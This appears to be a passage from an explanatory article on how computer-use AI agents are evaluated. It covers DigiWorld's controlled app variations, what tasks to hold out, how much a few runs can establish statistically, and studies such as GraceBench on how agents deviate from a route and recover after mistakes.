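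To follow the principles, designers have to build or adapt each app so that software can change its data and appearance. D'Oro and colleagues expect an equivalent for desktops and websites to take considerable engineering work. Testing also takes more runs. DigiWorld has over 8,000 possible versions per template, so the team tests each model on a sample, which still takes 7,740 runs, compared with 361 for a single pass through OSWorld. The added control also makes the tests somewhat less realistic, as it did in AppSim-Bench.

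In a talk described in AI Engineer's *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2026), D'Oro recommends that evaluators test whether recordings of successful runs still work on their benchmark. This takes little effort because they can use runs they already have. Passing the test rules out one shortcut, but others may remain. For example, a developer could train an agent on thousands of versions of DigiWorld's 15 apps until it handled any colour scheme or contact list, but the agent might still be unable to use an app outside that set.

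### Which tasks to keep back

Machine-learning researchers normally guard against memorisation with held-out tests, which are examples that developers can't see while they build a system. Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues argue that what to hold out should depend on how general an agent is meant to be. They distinguish four levels of generality, and they found that many agent benchmarks have inadequate held-out sets or none. The examples in the table are illustrations from ordinary office work.

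| What the agent is meant to handle | What the test should hold out | Example |
|---|---|---|
| One task under familiar conditions | new cases of the same kind | next month's invoices from the same suppliers |
| One task under changing conditions | cases of an unfamiliar kind | invoices in a new layout, or a redesigned accounts program |
| Many tasks in one field | whole tasks | a tax return, for an agent developed on invoices and payroll |
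| Tasks in any field | whole fields | medical records, for an agent developed on accounts |

Developers can exploit a weak test without meaning to. If they adjust an agent's prompt after each failure on a public set of tasks, they gradually fit the agent to that set. Kapoor and colleagues describe such shortcuts on WebArena.

DigiWorld's new amounts, contacts and themes provide evidence for the first two rows of the table but little for the last row, the one that matters for the generality claim. The CUA-World experiment came closer because it tested a small model on programs it hadn't trained on. Someone who wants to support a claim about computers in general needs to keep entire programs and kinds of work secret until the test, and to replace them once developers have seen them.

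Keeping tasks secret prevents outsiders from checking them for faults. Users could find many of OSWorld's faults because the benchmark was public. Publishing old tasks when new ones replace them would allow some of that checking, but only after scores on them had appeared.

### How much a few runs can establish

An evaluator who has seen three successes in three runs might report a success rate of 100%. The usual textbook formula for a 95% confidence interval seems to confirm it. With an observed success rate q in n runs, that formula gives

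q ± 1.96 × √(q(1 − q)/n)

When q is 1, the part after the plus-or-minus sign is zero, so under this formula three successes would prove that the agent never fails.

The Wilson interval avoids this by working backwards. For each possible true rate p, it asks whether the observed rate lies within 1.96 standard errors of p, and uses p to calculate the standard error. The interval contains every p that passes. If all n runs succeed, the lowest such rate is

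n / (n + 3.84)

One success in one run is therefore compatible with a true rate as low as 21%, and three in three with 44%.

| Successes with no failures | Lowest true rate, Wilson | Lowest true rate, exact method |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21% | 2.5% |
| 3 | 44% | 29% |
| 10 | 72% | 69% |
| 20 | 84% | 83% |
| 73 | 95% | 95% |

The exact method, which gave 2.5% for the single App Store run, is more cautious because its intervals must contain the true rate at least 95% of the time, whatever that rate is. Wilson intervals do so only on average across possible rates. For example, an agent with a true success rate of 20% will succeed on its first run one time in five, and the Wilson interval will then wrongly exclude 20%. The choice of method makes a large difference after one run but very little after twenty.

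Either way, an agent needs about 73 successes in a row to show that it meets the 95% success rate that Su considers necessary for many unsupervised jobs. The calculation also assumes that the evaluator counted every run, so it gives no valid interval for a single success that a presenter picked from an unknown number of takes.

#### A benchmark is not one long series of coin tosses

A benchmark has many more runs than a demonstration, but they aren't independent. Tasks in the same app share menus and layouts, and an agent that can't use the date picker will fail every task that needs it. Repeating each task makes the result for those tasks more precise, but it doesn't show how the agent would have done on other tasks.

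D'Oro and colleagues simulated a benchmark in which they knew the agent's true score. It had 15 apps, 8 tasks per app, 27 versions of each task and 3 runs of each version. If all 9,720 runs were independent, the margin of error would be about one percentage point. But the runs covered only 120 tasks, which the researchers made vary in difficulty as widely as they had seen on DigiWorld. That variation alone produced a margin of about 4.5 points.

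They calculated intervals with the bootstrap, in which a computer draws a new set of results at random from the existing ones, allowing repeats, and recalculates the score. It does this hundreds of times, and the interval is the range that contains the middle 95% of the scores. The interval depends on what the computer redraws. The researchers repeated the whole simulation 200 times and counted how often each interval contained the true score.

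| What the computer redraws | How often a "95%" interval contained the true score |
|---|---|
| Runs only | 17% |
| Runs and versions | 56% |
| Runs, versions and tasks | 95% |

An interval based on runs alone therefore missed the true score about five times in six. How often this happens depends on how much the tasks differ. In another simulation, where the tasks were closer in difficulty, such intervals contained the true score 60% of the time. Intervals based on all three levels contained it every time there, so they were wider than necessary.

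The researchers treat the 15 apps as fixed and never resample them, so even the widest of these intervals covers only other tasks of the same kind in the same apps. It does not estimate how the agent would do in different software, which matters for general computer use.

On DigiWorld, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Pro had overlapping intervals, so the test couldn't establish which was better overall, while GPT-5.4 was clearly behind both. The wider bootstrap intervals changed the conclusion in three individual apps, where the textbook formula indicated a winner but the bootstrap showed too little evidence to choose one. Most published comparisons between leading agents use far fewer than 7,740 runs per model, so a lead of two or three points in them deserves little weight.

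### What agents do after a mistake

An agent can also have a good deal of trouble before it succeeds, which a record of the success alone doesn't show. In *How GUI Agents Fail*, Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026) tested 11 models on 169 tasks in ten phone apps, including TikTok and a map service. Their benchmark, GraceBench, uses a map of each app's screens and the actions that lead from one to another. AI evaluators compared a video of every run with that app's map and labelled each step as progress, a standstill, a deviation from any sensible route or a return to one. People checked a sample of the labels.

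Of the 1,294 successful runs, 51.24% contained a deviation or a repetitive loop. Some detours were surely harmless, such as opening the wrong tab and closing it. In other apps, a detour might change a setting or send a message. A benchmark that checks only whether the agent reached its goal scores both kinds of run the same.

GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest success rate, 63.9%, but the lowest score for recovery ability, which combines how often and how quickly an agent gets back on course. It recovered from 56% to 58% of its deviations, depending on the style of instruction. Qwen3.8-Flash, given short instructions, recovered from 86% of its deviations but completed 38% of its tasks.

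That comparison is weaker evidence against GPT-5.6 Sol than it seems, because GraceBench scores each model on its own errors and can't show how two models would handle the same one. GPT-5.6 Sol left the route much less often than most other models, and its few mistakes may have been harder to reverse.

Zhang and colleagues found a link between recovering quickly from an error and completing the task. They compared runs of the same task in which the agent had gone wrong at about the same stage, after similar progress. When the agent returned to a sensible route within three decisions, it completed the task 25.9% of the time, compared with 12.8% when it didn't. Part of the difference could be because some errors were easier to recover from. Even among runs that recovered from every deviation, only 31% succeeded. The limit of 15 actions per run may have contributed to the failures, because each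 detour used up some of the actions.

GraceBench also compared instructions that stated only the goal with instructions that described a route step by step. Agents strayed less with the step-by-step version, but their success rates were about the same, 34.4% with directions and 35.2% without. On OSWorld, by contrast, it helped to specify exactly what the finished result should be. Agents may benefit more from a clear description of the result than from step-by-step directions.

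To compare how agents handle known errors, Bang and colleagues introduced the errors themselves. They replayed a successful recording to a chosen step, had a model make a deliberate mistake, and then let the agent under test take over. To check whether the agent had restored the earlier state, they required the screen to match and played the rest of the original recording to see whether the task still succeeded. Replaying recorded actions, which makes OSWorld easy to game, was useful here because it can reveal a changed file or setting that a screenshot doesn't show.

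Agents rarely undid the mistake without being told to. Claude Sonnet 4.6 restored the earlier state in 27.0% of cases when it had up to two steps, and in 6.4% when it had up to ten. GPT-5.4 did so in 17.9% and 5.2% of cases. The decline with extra steps suggests that the agents carried on with the task. That isn't always a fault, because a wrong number in a field can often be corrected without first returning to the blank field. The test counts such a correction as a failure to recover, so it measures how often agents undo mistakes more directly than how well they can fix them.

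When the researchers told the agents to go back and showed them the target screen, recovery rates rose by about 18 percentage points on average. General models such as Claude and GPT-5.4 gained the most. EvoCUA-32B, an open model trained specifically for computer use, gained little, possibly because its training consisted mainly of runs that moved straight towards the goal.

Better recovery from errors added little to the number of completed tasks. Claude Sonnet 4.6 went from 70.3% to 71.8% on OSWorld when a separate model checked for errors and prompted the agent to undo them. Each version was run only twice, so the difference could easily be chance. A small Qwen model gained between 0.8 and 4.9 points, depending on how much of its history it received. EvoCUA-32B fell from 54.9% to 51.6%, apparently because failed attempts to undo errors left it in a worse position.
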